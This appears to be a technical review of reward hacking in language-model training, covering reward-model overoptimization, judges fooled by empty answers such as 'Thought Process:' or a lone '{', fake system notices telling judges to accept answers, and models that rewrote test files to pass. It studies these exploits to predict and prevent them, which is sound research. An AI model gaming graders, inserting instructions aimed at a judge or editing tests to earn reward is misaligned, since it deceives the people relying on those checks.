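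Wang and colleagues report that policies trained with DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward model, also get worse in a similar way at high KL. They also report that repeatedly retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows the decline, but with diminishing benefits. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits this pattern. If its constants stay the same, dividing a fixed total distance d into k rounds adds b · d · log k to the final gold reward, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from ten to twenty.

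### Heavy-tailed errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied when a KL penalty can protect against errors in the reward. They write the learned reward as the true reward plus an error. The answer depends on how quickly larger errors become less likely. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, their probability falls at least as fast as some exponential function, while in a heavy-tailed distribution it falls more slowly than any exponential.

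If the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL arbitrarily close to zero. For example, a policy can raise the probability of scoring above a very high threshold t to 10/t, which adds at least about 10 points to the average reward. The table compares the KL for a heavy tail, where the starting probability of scoring above t is t⁻³, with the KL for a light tail, where it is e⁻ᵗ.

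| Threshold t | New probability of scoring above t | KL with the heavy tail | KL with the light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, a higher threshold gives the same gain in reward with almost no divergence from the starting model. The policy behaves exactly like that model except for one response in 100,000, so if the true reward is light-tailed, the average true reward hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The term can mislead, since failing to improve the true reward isn't necessarily a disaster.

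The same distinction appears in the formula for the best policy. With a heavy tail, its sum Z is infinite for every β, so no best policy exists, however strong the KL penalty is.

With light tails, a limited KL allows only a limited gain in reward. If the error is also independent of an unbounded true reward, weakening the penalty makes the true reward grow without limit. The independence assumption is essential. The paper gives an example in which true quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, but only responses with quality between −1 and 1 have errors, and those errors vary widely. The highest scores then come almost entirely from these mediocre responses. (The paper says that average quality tends to 0 as the score rises. It should tend to 1, but either way it stays mediocre.)

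### Measuring the tails of real reward models

A real model has finitely many possible responses of a given length, so its rewards can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. They can still look heavy-tailed over the range a policy might reach. Kwa and colleagues tested for this in two open reward models, a model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, which has 7 billion.

They first scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normal, while the results for Starling were ambiguous. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model also looked roughly normal. These responses are more relevant than random tokens because the chat model is something like the policy that optimization would start from.

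Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring strings with a faster version of GCG. The best string they found scored 2.24, but its log probability under the Llama model was about −1,340. A policy that wrote this string 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like the Llama model would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from that model, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. With the same KL divergence, a policy could instead write only responses that score in the top 1 in 600,000 of the model's ordinary responses.

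It is more useful to report an extreme string's score along with the β below which a KL-penalized policy would prefer the string to an average response. A string can reveal a serious defect in the reward model even when the KL penalty for producing it far outweighs the reward. For this string, β would have to be below about 0.002.

The search could have missed higher-scoring inputs, since it ran for only 1,000 steps and, as with any local search, its best score is only a lower bound on the maximum. When rewards are light-tailed, the errors usually are too, but this isn't guaranteed.

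Kwa and colleagues' result also appears to conflict with that of Gao and colleagues, whose policies got worse even though reward models seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors depend on quality, so the responses a reward model overrates most tend to be bad. If they're right, a developer can't rule out ordinary overoptimization by showing that a reward model has light tails.

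Developers can also cap the reward. Capping the rewards in the three-response example at 3 leaves their order unchanged, but the third response's share at β = 0.25 falls from nearly 100% to 0.0005%. A cap does harm when very large rewards are accurate. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, which would lose its incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses if its reward had narrow limits.

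### What low scores do

High and low scores affect a policy differently. Suppose a typical response scores 2, and two equally common alternatives score −5 and −50. With β at 0.5, the formula multiplies the odds of the first alternative, relative to the typical response, by about 10⁻⁶, and those of the second by about 10⁻⁴⁵. The policy will practically never write either one, so the 45-point difference between them has almost no effect.

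GRPO also limits the effect of very low scores. In a group of eight responses, no advantage can be below about −2.5, however low the score. But an extreme score increases the group's standard deviation. If seven responses score between 1 and 2 and the eighth scores −50, a one-point difference among the seven changes their advantages by only about 0.05, so the policy learns little from that prompt except to avoid the eighth response.

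Avoiding a kind of response also takes much less KL divergence than promoting a rare one. A policy that stops writing a kind of response that made up 5% of its output moves by only 0.05 nats, while making a one-in-100-million response nearly certain takes 18.4 nats. Training can therefore remove common responses long before it reaches a maximum that the original policy would almost never produce.

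A pessimum shows what a policy will avoid, but this matters only if the policy would otherwise have written it. The token ".assertFalse" can have the lowest score in the vocabulary without changing any chatbot's answers, because no chatbot would have used it anyway. A low score for a legitimate topic is more serious. Suppose 20% of a starting policy's answers to some question mention a topic, and those answers score one point lower than the rest, a gap far too small to put them near the bottom of any ranking. With β at 0.1, the best policy mentions the topic in about 0.001% of answers.

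Some reward models give low scores to names for groups of people. If that penalty carries over from single words to full answers, a policy optimized against these models is therefore likely to omit those names. Omission is most likely when mentioning the group is optional, as in a list of notable scientists. If every reasonable answer must name the group, they all lose the same number of points, so the penalty doesn't change how they rank.

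An omission is also harder to notice than an odd phrase that appears in every answer, because a reader would have to compare the trained policy's responses with the starting model's to see what had disappeared.

### A policy trained towards the minimum

The order of the lowest-scoring responses matters a great deal if someone reverses the reward. Ziegler and colleagues did this by accident in 2019 while training GPT-2 to continue stories in a positive and happy way, using a reward model fitted to human choices. They had told labelers to treat sexually explicit or offensive continuations as strongly negative, even if they expressed a positive attitude.

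A code change then flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the change also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. The paper gives no further details, but the policy stayed close to natural language, so the two flips presumably canceled out for the penalty and reversed only the learned reward.

The policy quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the story began innocently. The researchers were asleep during the run and found out only when it had finished. They described the output as "maximally bad" and suggested giving labelers a way to stop training, like the cord Toyota workers can pull to halt a production line.

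With the reward reversed, the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(−r(y)/β), so the responses that training normally suppresses become the most favored. The KL penalty kept the policy's responses fluent, and the lowest-scoring fluent responses were those that labelers had learned to reject most strongly. In a search over all possible strings, the same reward model's lowest-scoring input might well have been meaningless, much like the ".assertFalse" found by the token search.

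## Comparing search results with what trained policies exploit

The most direct test of whether a search predicts reward hacking is to search a reward model for high-scoring bad responses, train a policy against the same model, and compare the results. Tiwari and colleagues did both the search and the training with process reward models. Other groups have tested fixed strings on judges and trained policies on the judges' verdicts.

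### Gradient search on three process reward models

Tiwari and colleagues tested three public models that score solutions to mathematics problems. Two were Skywork models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the third was a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The Skywork models estimate at each step how likely the solution is to succeed, so the researchers used the last step's score as the reward. The Qwen model identifies the first error, so the researchers used its lowest step score as the reward.

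The problems came from the AIME, a difficult American contest for high school students. The researchers took eight flawed solutions to problems from 2024 and searched for one string of tokens that would raise their average score. They optimized a weighted mixture of tokens at each position until it settled on a single token, instead of using GCG. They then tried the string on eight solutions to problems from 2025. These are the average scores with and without 100 optimized tokens.

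| Reward model | 2024, without | 2024, with | 2025, without | 2025, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0.237 | 0.954 | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork 7B | 0.287 | 0.346 | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.658 | 0.437 | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The strings that wrongly scored high on the smaller Skywork model were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". The search barely changed the larger Skywork model's score. The researchers think the larger model's size gives it some protection, but the search may have worked less well on it.

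For the Qwen model, the search lowered the score because it had to insert something. A single optimized token cut the score to 0.355, and using 100 tokens recovered only part of the loss. Averages over eight solutions are also rough. With nothing inserted, the Qwen model's average was 0.658 for one year's solutions and 0.287 for the other's. Still, anyone choosing a reward model from this table would probably have picked the Qwen one as the hardest to exploit.

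### Training against the same models

The researchers next used GRPO to train a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on the 2024 problems, with the process reward model's score as the only reward. With the smaller Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but the policy's accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. With the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps, accuracy fell to zero, and the policy wrote only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

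A harmless sentence with no mistake in it gets a near-perfect score from a reward model that looks for mistakes. The gradient search couldn't find this exploit because it kept the flawed solution and only inserted tokens before it. Suppose a solution has five steps that score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8. Its reward is the lowest of these, 0.2, so inserted text helps only if it makes the wrong third step look right. A policy can replace all five steps with one harmless sentence that scores 0.99.

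Adding text can inflate the Skywork models' rewards more easily because the reward is just the last step's score. If the same solution ended with an impressive-sounding sixth step that scored 0.95, its reward would be 0.95 despite the earlier mistake. Both the search and the policy could exploit this.

The search and the policy may not have found the same flaw. The search produced strings of connecting words, while the policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. Both may have exploited the reward model's tendency to give high scores to text that sounds mathematical, but the researchers don't report whether the policy started using the tokens from the search. The search results were enough to predict that the reward could rise without correct answers, but not that the policy would raise it by writing elaborate wrong solutions.

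### How much of the gain was style

To find out what the Skywork model was rewarding, the researchers rephrased the trained policy's solutions to the 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The starting policy's solutions had averaged 0.246. The trained policy's solutions averaged 0.641 before rephrasing and 0.472 after. Rephrasing therefore removed 43% of the gain (0.169 of 0.395), and the researchers attribute that share to style.

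The remaining 57%, labeled the content component, isn't evidence of better mathematics, since training had hardly improved accuracy on the 2024 problems. Rephrasing preserves the number of steps, their order and the amount of algebra, and the reward model may overrate any of these. So probably well over 43% of the gain had nothing to do with sound reasoning.

### Did simple edits foreshadow the exploits?

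Before the search and the training runs, the researchers tested the two 7-billion-parameter models on edited solutions. They used GPT-4o to make eight kinds of edits, four that preserved the meaning and four that should have lowered the score. These are the average changes in score for five of the eight kinds.

| Edit | Qwen 7B | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
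| Change the numbers in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add a false assumption to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Replace the question with an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

In hindsight, the Qwen results hinted that an empty sentence could score well. A false assumption lowered the score by 0.78 points, but removing the question lowered it by only 0.07, as if the score depended on whether the text contained errors and very little on whether it answered anything.

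The hint is weak, however, partly because the paper's results for unrelated questions conflict. According to the text, the Qwen model mostly ignored the mismatch and the Skywork model's scores typically fell by about 0.8, but the averages in the table show a larger fall for Qwen. Also, none of the eight edits cut a solution short. Scoring only the first sentence of each solution would have tested for this exploit directly, with almost no effort.

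For Skywork, editing ordinary solutions gave a misleading result. Rephrasing them changed the score by only 0.02, and the researchers concluded that the model was largely indifferent to style. But rephrasing the trained policy's solutions lowered the score by about eight times as much. The two tests used Skywork models of different sizes, so the comparison isn't exact, but it makes sense that wording would matter more after a whole training run has adjusted it to the reward.

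### How far these results extend

The policy was small and the problems were far too hard for it. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so an accuracy of 3–4% means it solved about one. Even a perfect reward might not have helped, because GRPO provides no training signal when all the answers in a group are wrong and get the same reward. The low accuracy therefore doesn't show that a better reward model would have produced a better policy.

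On easier problems, correct solutions would have competed with the exploits. That might have helped with the Skywork model, whose reward stayed below its maximum. It would have helped less with the Qwen model, since no correct solution can score higher than the empty sentence.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers used as rewards, provides some evidence from easier problems. It describes another group's experiment in which training on a process reward model cut a policy's accuracy on grade-school word problems from 71% to 31%. The policy could solve most of the problems before this training, so process reward models can also do damage on problems that a policy can already solve.

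### Judges that accept an opening phrase

Researchers sometimes tested judges for an exploit only after a policy had found it in training. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a failed training run in which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged whether responses from a much smaller policy, Qwen2.5-7B, matched the reference answers. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens.

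The researchers then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. In 94% of cases its entire response was "Thought Process:", and in another 3% it was "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of the responses correct.

This led them to test 12 judges on questions from five datasets, using ten empty responses, including a blank space, a colon, "Solution" and "Thought process:". The table shows the average false-positive rate for some of the judges, along with the highest rate for any one response on any one dataset.

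| Judge | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Repaired judge, 7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The problem still occurs in newer judges. Lyu and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted a lone "{" on 84.7% of problems, though another 2026 model, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted almost none of their test strings.

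High accuracy on an ordinary benchmark did not mean that a judge would reject empty responses. On VerifyBench, a benchmark for judges, Qwen2.5 72B was right 94% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B 89%, yet the larger model accepted empty responses about five times as often. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves and then compare their own answer, instead of the response, with the reference. Consistent with this, removing the question from the 72B judge's prompt cut its average false-positive rate from 88% to zero on grade-school problems and from 79% to 3% on MATH, a set of competition problems. On open-ended questions, where the judge often needs the question, the rate fell only from 62% to 50%.

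Asking a judge to reason before deciding did not reliably help. With reasoning and a majority vote over five attempts, Qwen2.5 7B's false-positive rate on grade-school problems rose from 13% to 88%.

The false-positive rates fit the failed training run, but they didn't predict it, because the researchers chose the test responses after seeing the run. The rates also don't explain why the policy settled on "Thought Process:" rather than "Solution", since the 72B judge accepted them at similar rates on the MATH problems (87.8% and 88.6%). The difference presumably came from the policy's existing tendencies, such as how it usually began its answers.

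### A repair without a training run

To fix the flaw, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 questions and kept only the first sentence of each. These sentences typically introduce a solution without carrying it out. The researchers labeled them all as wrong answers, added them to 160,000 ordinary examples of judged responses, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on the combined data. None of the ten test responses appeared among the added sentences.

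The repaired judge almost never accepted an empty response, and it agreed with human judgments about as well as GPT-4o did. But another judge, trained from the same model on only the 160,000 ordinary examples, had an average false-positive rate of 1.1%, compared with the original 12.6%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from ordinary training as a judge, with the added sentences removing most of the remaining false positives.

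Zhao and colleagues don't report training a policy against the repaired judge, so it's unclear whether a policy would learn another way to fool it. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) tested the repaired judge on a large collection of other strings. For 9.6% of MATH problems, the judge accepted at least one of these strings as a complete response. Adding a string to a wrong solution never made the judge accept that solution.

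### The more accurate judge was the one exploited

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared a judge with a fine-tuned version of it. They needed a judge because simple rules reject many correct answers, such as 45° when the reference answer is π/4. During training, the rules checked each answer first, and the judge checked only those the rules rejected.

The first judge was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a general reasoning model. The second was the same model, fine-tuned on about 20,000 of its own judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's. Both judges' prompts contained the reference answer and the policy's answer, and the second judge's prompt also included the question. On answers that the rules had not accepted, the second judge had higher precision (the share of accepted answers that were right), at 0.73 compared with 0.68, and higher recall (the share of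 right answers that were accepted), at 0.62 compared with 0.49.

They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against each judge, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the gold reward. With the original judge, the training reward and gold reward stayed close. With the fine-tuned judge, they diverged after about 450 steps, and the gold reward later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a lone "{" or a long run of gibberish. In one case, the judge wrote that "{" was a set containing the correct number, so the answers were equivalent.

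Afterwards, Huang and colleagues tested the judges with 13 kinds of fake answers to 471 problems. The fine-tuned judge accepted 18.8% of them on average and the original judge accepted 12.3%, so the original was also vulnerable. It accepted gibberish about twice as often as the fine-tuned judge, 20.8% of the time compared with 10.6%. Someone who saw only the gibberish results would have expected the policy to exploit the original judge, but it exploited the fine-tuned one.

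The researchers suggest that their policy wasn't strong enough to exploit the original judge. This can't be the whole explanation, because both runs started from the same policy, which produced "{" and gibberish in one of them. How often each judge accepts a lone "{" may also matter. When Lyu and colleagues retested the judges, the fine-tuned one accepted it on 63% of problems and the original on only 13%. Huang and colleagues had averaged over several symbols, which mostly hid this gap. The different prompts may explain part of it, since the two Qwen judges that Zhao and colleagues tested without the question accepted fewer empty responses.

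Chance may also have played a part. The policy exploited the fine-tuned judge on all three training datasets, but the researchers trained against the original judge on only one. A flaw that policies exploit in only some runs might not appear in a single run.

The test results did match the training results for xVerify-3B, a judge that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning. It accepted only 0.4% of the fake answers, and when a policy was trained against it, the gap between the training reward and the gold reward never exceeded 0.004.

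### Replacing a solution or adding to it

Li and colleagues also measured how much a string's placement matters. They collected short, natural-looking strings that changed judges' verdicts from no to yes, and tested them on six general-purpose judges with four datasets. When a string replaced the whole response, at least one worked on more than 90% of problems in 22 of the 24 judge-dataset pairs. When they added the strings to a wrong solution instead, the false-positive rate was at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges.

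The Qwen process reward model showed a similar difference. Unlike a wrong solution, a response with no solution contains nothing for an evaluator to reject. Tests that only add text to existing solutions can therefore miss a policy's easiest exploit, which is to stop answering. Developers could check for this by scoring empty responses, first sentences and solutions cut off at various points.

Li and colleagues used GRPO to train policies against a 30-billion-parameter Qwen judge, with ten runs on each of two datasets. Five of the ten runs on MATH and three of the ten on grade-school problems collapsed, with the policy earning reward for wrong or empty answers. The judge was the same in every run, so its flaws alone can't explain why only some runs collapsed. The researchers also fine-tuned the judge to reject strings from their search, and none of the 20 runs with this hardened judge collapsed.

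Gupta and Joshi report that a new search still found strings that the hardened judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. As with Huang and colleagues' original judge, a search could find failures that the policies didn't exploit.

### When the search and the policy agree

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from a checker's errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the policy can find and reproduce them. The clearest evidence comes from experiments where researchers built in the flaws. A policy trained with a checker that wrongly rewarded the word "python" fell to 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for one trained with a correct checker. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it. In another study, researchers gave judges eight biases, and policies never exploited two of them.

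This evidence comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Researchers in the cases below often designed their tests after seeing an exploit, which makes the test results more likely to agree with what the policy exploited.

| Study | Reward | Search or fixed tests | Training | Agreement and likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
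| Tiwari and colleagues | Skywork 1.5B | Raised scores of flawed solutions to 0.95 | Reward above 0.8, accuracy under 4% | Agreed, because added text can change the last step's score |
| Tiwari and colleagues | Qwen 7B | Lowered the score | Reward of 1.0 for an empty sentence | Disagreed, because the search couldn't delete the wrong steps |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5 72B judge | Accepted "Thought process:" on 67% to 91% of questions | 94% of responses were that phrase | Agreed, but the tests came after the exploit |
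| Huang and colleagues | Fine-tuned judge | Accepted 18.8% of fake answers | Exploited with "{" and gibberish | Agreed, but some tests copied the exploit |
| Huang and colleagues | Original judge | Accepted 12.3% of fake answers | No exploit | Disagreed, perhaps because it accepted "{" less often, or by chance |
| Huang and colleagues | xVerify-3B | Accepted 0.4% of fake answers | No exploit | Agreed, because fake answers almost never earned a reward |
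| Li and colleagues | Qwen3 30B judge | Some string worked on nearly every problem | 8 of 20 runs collapsed | Partly agreed, since the outcome varied between runs |
| Li and colleagues | Hardened Qwen3 30B judge | New strings still worked some of the time | None of 20 runs collapsed | Disagreed, perhaps because policies rarely write the remaining strings |
| Bukharin and colleagues | 8B reward model | Adv-RM succeeded on every test prompt | Ordinary training produced such responses on 8% of test prompts | Disagreed, because ordinary training doesn't reward a response for being bad |

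## Predicting the first flaw a policy exploits

Before training, Lyu and colleagues tried to predict which of a judge's flaws a policy would exploit first. They tested which kinds of bad answers the judge accepts and measured how often the starting policy gives each kind.

### Exposure

Reinforcement learning strengthens a bad answer only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues multiply how often the starting policy produces a given kind of bad answer (its propensity) by how often the judge accepts it (the false-positive rate). The product, called exposure, is the rate at which that kind of answer earns reward at the start of training.

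Suppose a policy writes 256 responses in each training step. It answers with a lone "{" 4% of the time and the judge accepts half of these answers, so "{" earns about 5 rewards per step. It answers "True" 0.3% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of these answers, so "True" earns about 0.7 rewards per step. The "{" answer earns more than seven times as many rewards, even though a test of the judge alone would rank "True" as the worse flaw.

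### Seeding the patterns

Lyu and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics problems. The only reward used in training was a judge's verdict. A rule-based checker supplied the gold reward, which the policy never saw. They studied 14 patterns of bad answer, 13 of them from the tests by Huang and colleagues. The patterns included single symbols, gibberish, claims that the answer was provably correct, and fake system notices with instructions for the judge to accept it. They measured false-positive rates by giving seven judges a typical string for each pattern as the answer to 471 problems.

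The policy almost never wrote such answers on its own, with only 19 of its 174,760 responses fitting any of the patterns. Even if a judge accepted all of them, the policy would earn a reward this way only about once every 36 steps. The researchers therefore raised the propensities by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the test strings.

Each string appeared in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the fine-tuning examples. The researchers made three versions of the policy and rotated the percentages so that every string had each one once. This let them vary a string's propensity while keeping its false-positive rate the same. They then measured the propensities by sampling 4,000 responses from each version on hard problems and another 4,000 on easy ones.

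Of the 36 main runs, 24 covered every combination of four judges, three starting policies and two levels of difficulty. Nine tested the other three judges on hard problems, and three were controls without seeded strings. Every 10 steps, the researchers tested the policy on 200 responses. They counted a pattern as exploited when the share of responses that fit the pattern, were wrong and fooled the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two tests in a row.

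### Which pattern came first

The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. The table shows how often each measure picked out the first pattern exploited. It also gives the AUROC for the 24 runs with the four main judges. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen exploited pattern scores higher than a randomly chosen unexploited one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Measure | Named the first exploited pattern | AUROC |
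|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 runs | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 runs | 0.847 |
| Judge's inaccuracy on ordinary answers | Cannot distinguish patterns | 0.379 |

The false-positive rate's AUROCs are almost as high as exposure's because most of the comparisons are easy. Judges rejected many of the strings nearly every time, so any sensible measure would rule those out. Predicting which pattern the policy exploits first is harder, and the false-positive rate identified it only half the time. In five runs, the first pattern exploited had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

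If anything, policies exploited the more accurate judges more (last row), but four judges are too few to establish this. Exposure is also consistent with the puzzling result of Huang and colleagues, whose policy exploited a fine-tuned judge but not the less accurate original. In the new runs on hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge all three times and the original once.

The 12 runs are not fully independent because they started from only three fine-tuned policies, and runs from the same policy shared its propensities. Lyu and colleagues also counted by starting policy, including six made for later runs. Exposure correctly predicted the first flaw exploited for all nine policies, propensity for four, and the false-positive rate for two.

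Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. The number of steps before onset was roughly 280 divided by the pattern's expected rewards per step, as it would be if exploitation began after a fixed number of rewards, though the actual number varied from 234 to 804. In the example above, exploitation of "{" would begin around step 55, while "True" on its own would need about 400 steps, longer than these runs lasted. In the main runs, exploitation never began for a pattern that started below 1.92 rewards per step.

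### Two patterns at a time

The seeded strings made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data in the main runs, far more than any real dataset would contain by accident. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more experiments, each with only two seeded patterns, together making up 3% to 3.8% of the data. In each pair, one pattern had the higher propensity and the other had the higher false-positive rate. They recorded their predictions before training. These are three of the six runs.

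| Judge | Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Expected rewards per step | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Claim of proof | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| Qwen2.5 7B | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 7B | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | No |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Claim of proof | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes |
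| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

The other three runs repeated these pairs with new random seeds, and the policy exploited the same patterns first. Exposure correctly predicted the first pattern exploited in all six runs. The false-positive rate alone would have given the wrong prediction in four of them, and propensity alone would have done so in the two with the fake system notice.

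Exploitation always began within the predicted window, but the windows were wide. In the run shown in the table's first two rows, exploitation was predicted to begin at step 82, with a window from 44 to 153, and it began at step 60. In all six runs, it began earlier than the central prediction.

The winner's exposure was more than twice the other pattern's in every run, so these experiments don't show how well exposure predicts the winner when the two are close. They also don't prove that multiplying propensity by the false-positive rate is exactly right. In the main runs, formulas that gave the logarithm of propensity between about 0.5 and 1.7 times the weight of the logarithm of the false-positive rate also predicted every winner.

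### Blocking one pattern

A developer who finds a flaw in a judge might write a rule that rejects responses that exploit it. Lyu and colleagues simulated this by repeating four of their runs with one pattern always rejected. Exposure correctly predicted the winner in three of the four runs, propensity in two, and the false-positive rate in none.

Two of these runs blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, but the policy still exploited the same pattern as before, so fixing the judge's worst-looking flaw would not have helped. The other two runs blocked the pattern the policy had originally exploited. Its use of a different pattern then rose sharply, only 10 steps later than the original in one run and 20 in the other.

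In the run where exposure failed, it predicted that the policy would first exploit the fake system notice. The judge accepted that notice 30% of the time, but it also accepted 26% of the starting policy's ordinary responses, so writing the notice was hardly better than answering normally. The policy instead exploited a claim of authority, which had slightly lower exposure but a much higher false-positive rate.

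### Why exploitation needed hard problems

Exposure counts rewards, but their effect in GRPO depends on how the rest of the group did. Suppose a judge accepts a share q of a group of eight responses. The mean reward is q and the standard deviation is √(8q(1−q)/7), so each accepted response has an advantage of

(1 − q) / √(8q(1−q)/7) = √(7(1−q)/(8q)).

Hard problems were those the original policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts, and easy problems were those it had solved in five to seven. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the responses to hard problems and about two thirds of the responses to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems but only 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

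All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in problem difficulty. The policy exploited the judge on the hard problems alone in seven pairs, and on the easy problems alone in none. Some patterns on easy problems started at as many as 9.4 rewards per step and still didn't spread.

The size of the advantage is only part of the reason, because the judge rejects some copies of an exploit and those count against it. If the judge accepts a pattern with probability f, the pattern's average advantage is proportional to

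(f − q) / √(q(1−q)).

A pattern accepted half the time has an average advantage of about +0.7 when q is 21% and about −0.3 when q is 64%. Training would therefore make this pattern rarer on easy problems, even though it often earns a reward. Multiplying average advantage by propensity gave an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.974 for exposure, though the researchers treated this as a secondary analysis.

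The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap. If it does, developers face a tradeoff, because the problems where a policy learns the most from a rare correct answer are also those where it learns the most from a rare exploit.

### Later takeovers

Exposure predicts only which pattern spreads first. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, "{" crossed the threshold first in both two-pattern runs, at step 40. "Thought process:" crossed it at step 50 in one run and step 170 in the other, and by step 300 it had replaced "{" in both. The second pattern also replaced the first in one of the runs that paired a claim of proof with a claim of authority.

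A pattern becomes more common when the judge accepts it more often than the average response in its group. At the start, the judge accepts about 21% of all responses, so both "{" at 69% and "Thought process:" at 86% have an advantage. "{" spreads first because the policy writes it more often. Once nearly every response is "{", the average acceptance rate approaches 69% and "{" loses its advantage. The judge still accepts "Thought process:" more often than average, so that pattern keeps spreading.

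Lyu and colleagues saw a second pattern become common in six runs, and each time it had a higher false-positive rate than the first. But a pattern can take over only if the policy still writes it. In one run with two patterns, the claim of proof had the higher false-positive rate, but the policy had already stopped writing it, so the first pattern remained dominant.

The string that a judge accepts most often therefore matters more as training goes on, provided the policy still samples it. Searching for that string is a poor way to predict how hacking begins, but a better way to predict where a long run might end. In principle, correct answers should beat every exploit, since the judge accepts nearly all correct answers. But the original policy solved the hard problems in only about 17% of attempts, and it has few chances to improve once an exploit fills nearly every group.

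### Exploitation without seeding

No exploitation occurred in the three control runs. In another unseeded run, against the fine-tuned judge from Huang and colleagues, only five of the policy's 76,800 responses fit a pattern. Lyu and colleagues have therefore shown that exposure predicts exploitation after someone has raised the propensities, but not that it predicts exploitation that arises naturally.

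The policies trained by Zhao's and Huang's groups fooled their judges without deliberate seeding. This is hard to explain with the timing rule, which predicts exploitation only after more than 10,000 steps at the natural propensities of the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. Huang's group saw it after about 450. Their larger policy may have started with much higher propensities, or it may have reached the exploits gradually, through responses that didn't yet fit a pattern. Measuring exposure in the original experiments would be an obvious next step.

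All the runs used one small policy and lasted 300 steps, and the researchers looked only for patterns they already knew. A larger policy might find a pattern they didn't look for. The runs also had no KL penalty. Such a penalty favors a tilted distribution, in which a rare response needs a larger reward to become common, so low propensity might matter for longer in runs that use one.

The number of samples also limits what an audit can rule out. If a pattern never appears in 4,000 responses, its exposure is probably below 0.19 rewards per step. By the timing rule, exploitation would then take about 1,500 steps or more, so 4,000 responses are enough for a run of 300 steps but not for one of several thousand.

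### Where propensity comes from

Ordinary training data can contain exploits by accident. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) asked models to combine numbers to reach a target. The models could edit both their solution file and the file that tested it, so they could also earn the reward by rewriting the test. Only two of eight models learned to cheat when trained directly with reinforcement learning.

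The researchers then tried fine-tuning models on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They kept only solutions that passed the test, but about 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. Two models that had previously been honest now reached peak cheating rates of 80% to 90%, while Llama 3.1 8B still didn't learn to cheat. When the researchers removed the cheating solutions before fine-tuning the most susceptible model, cheating stayed near zero.

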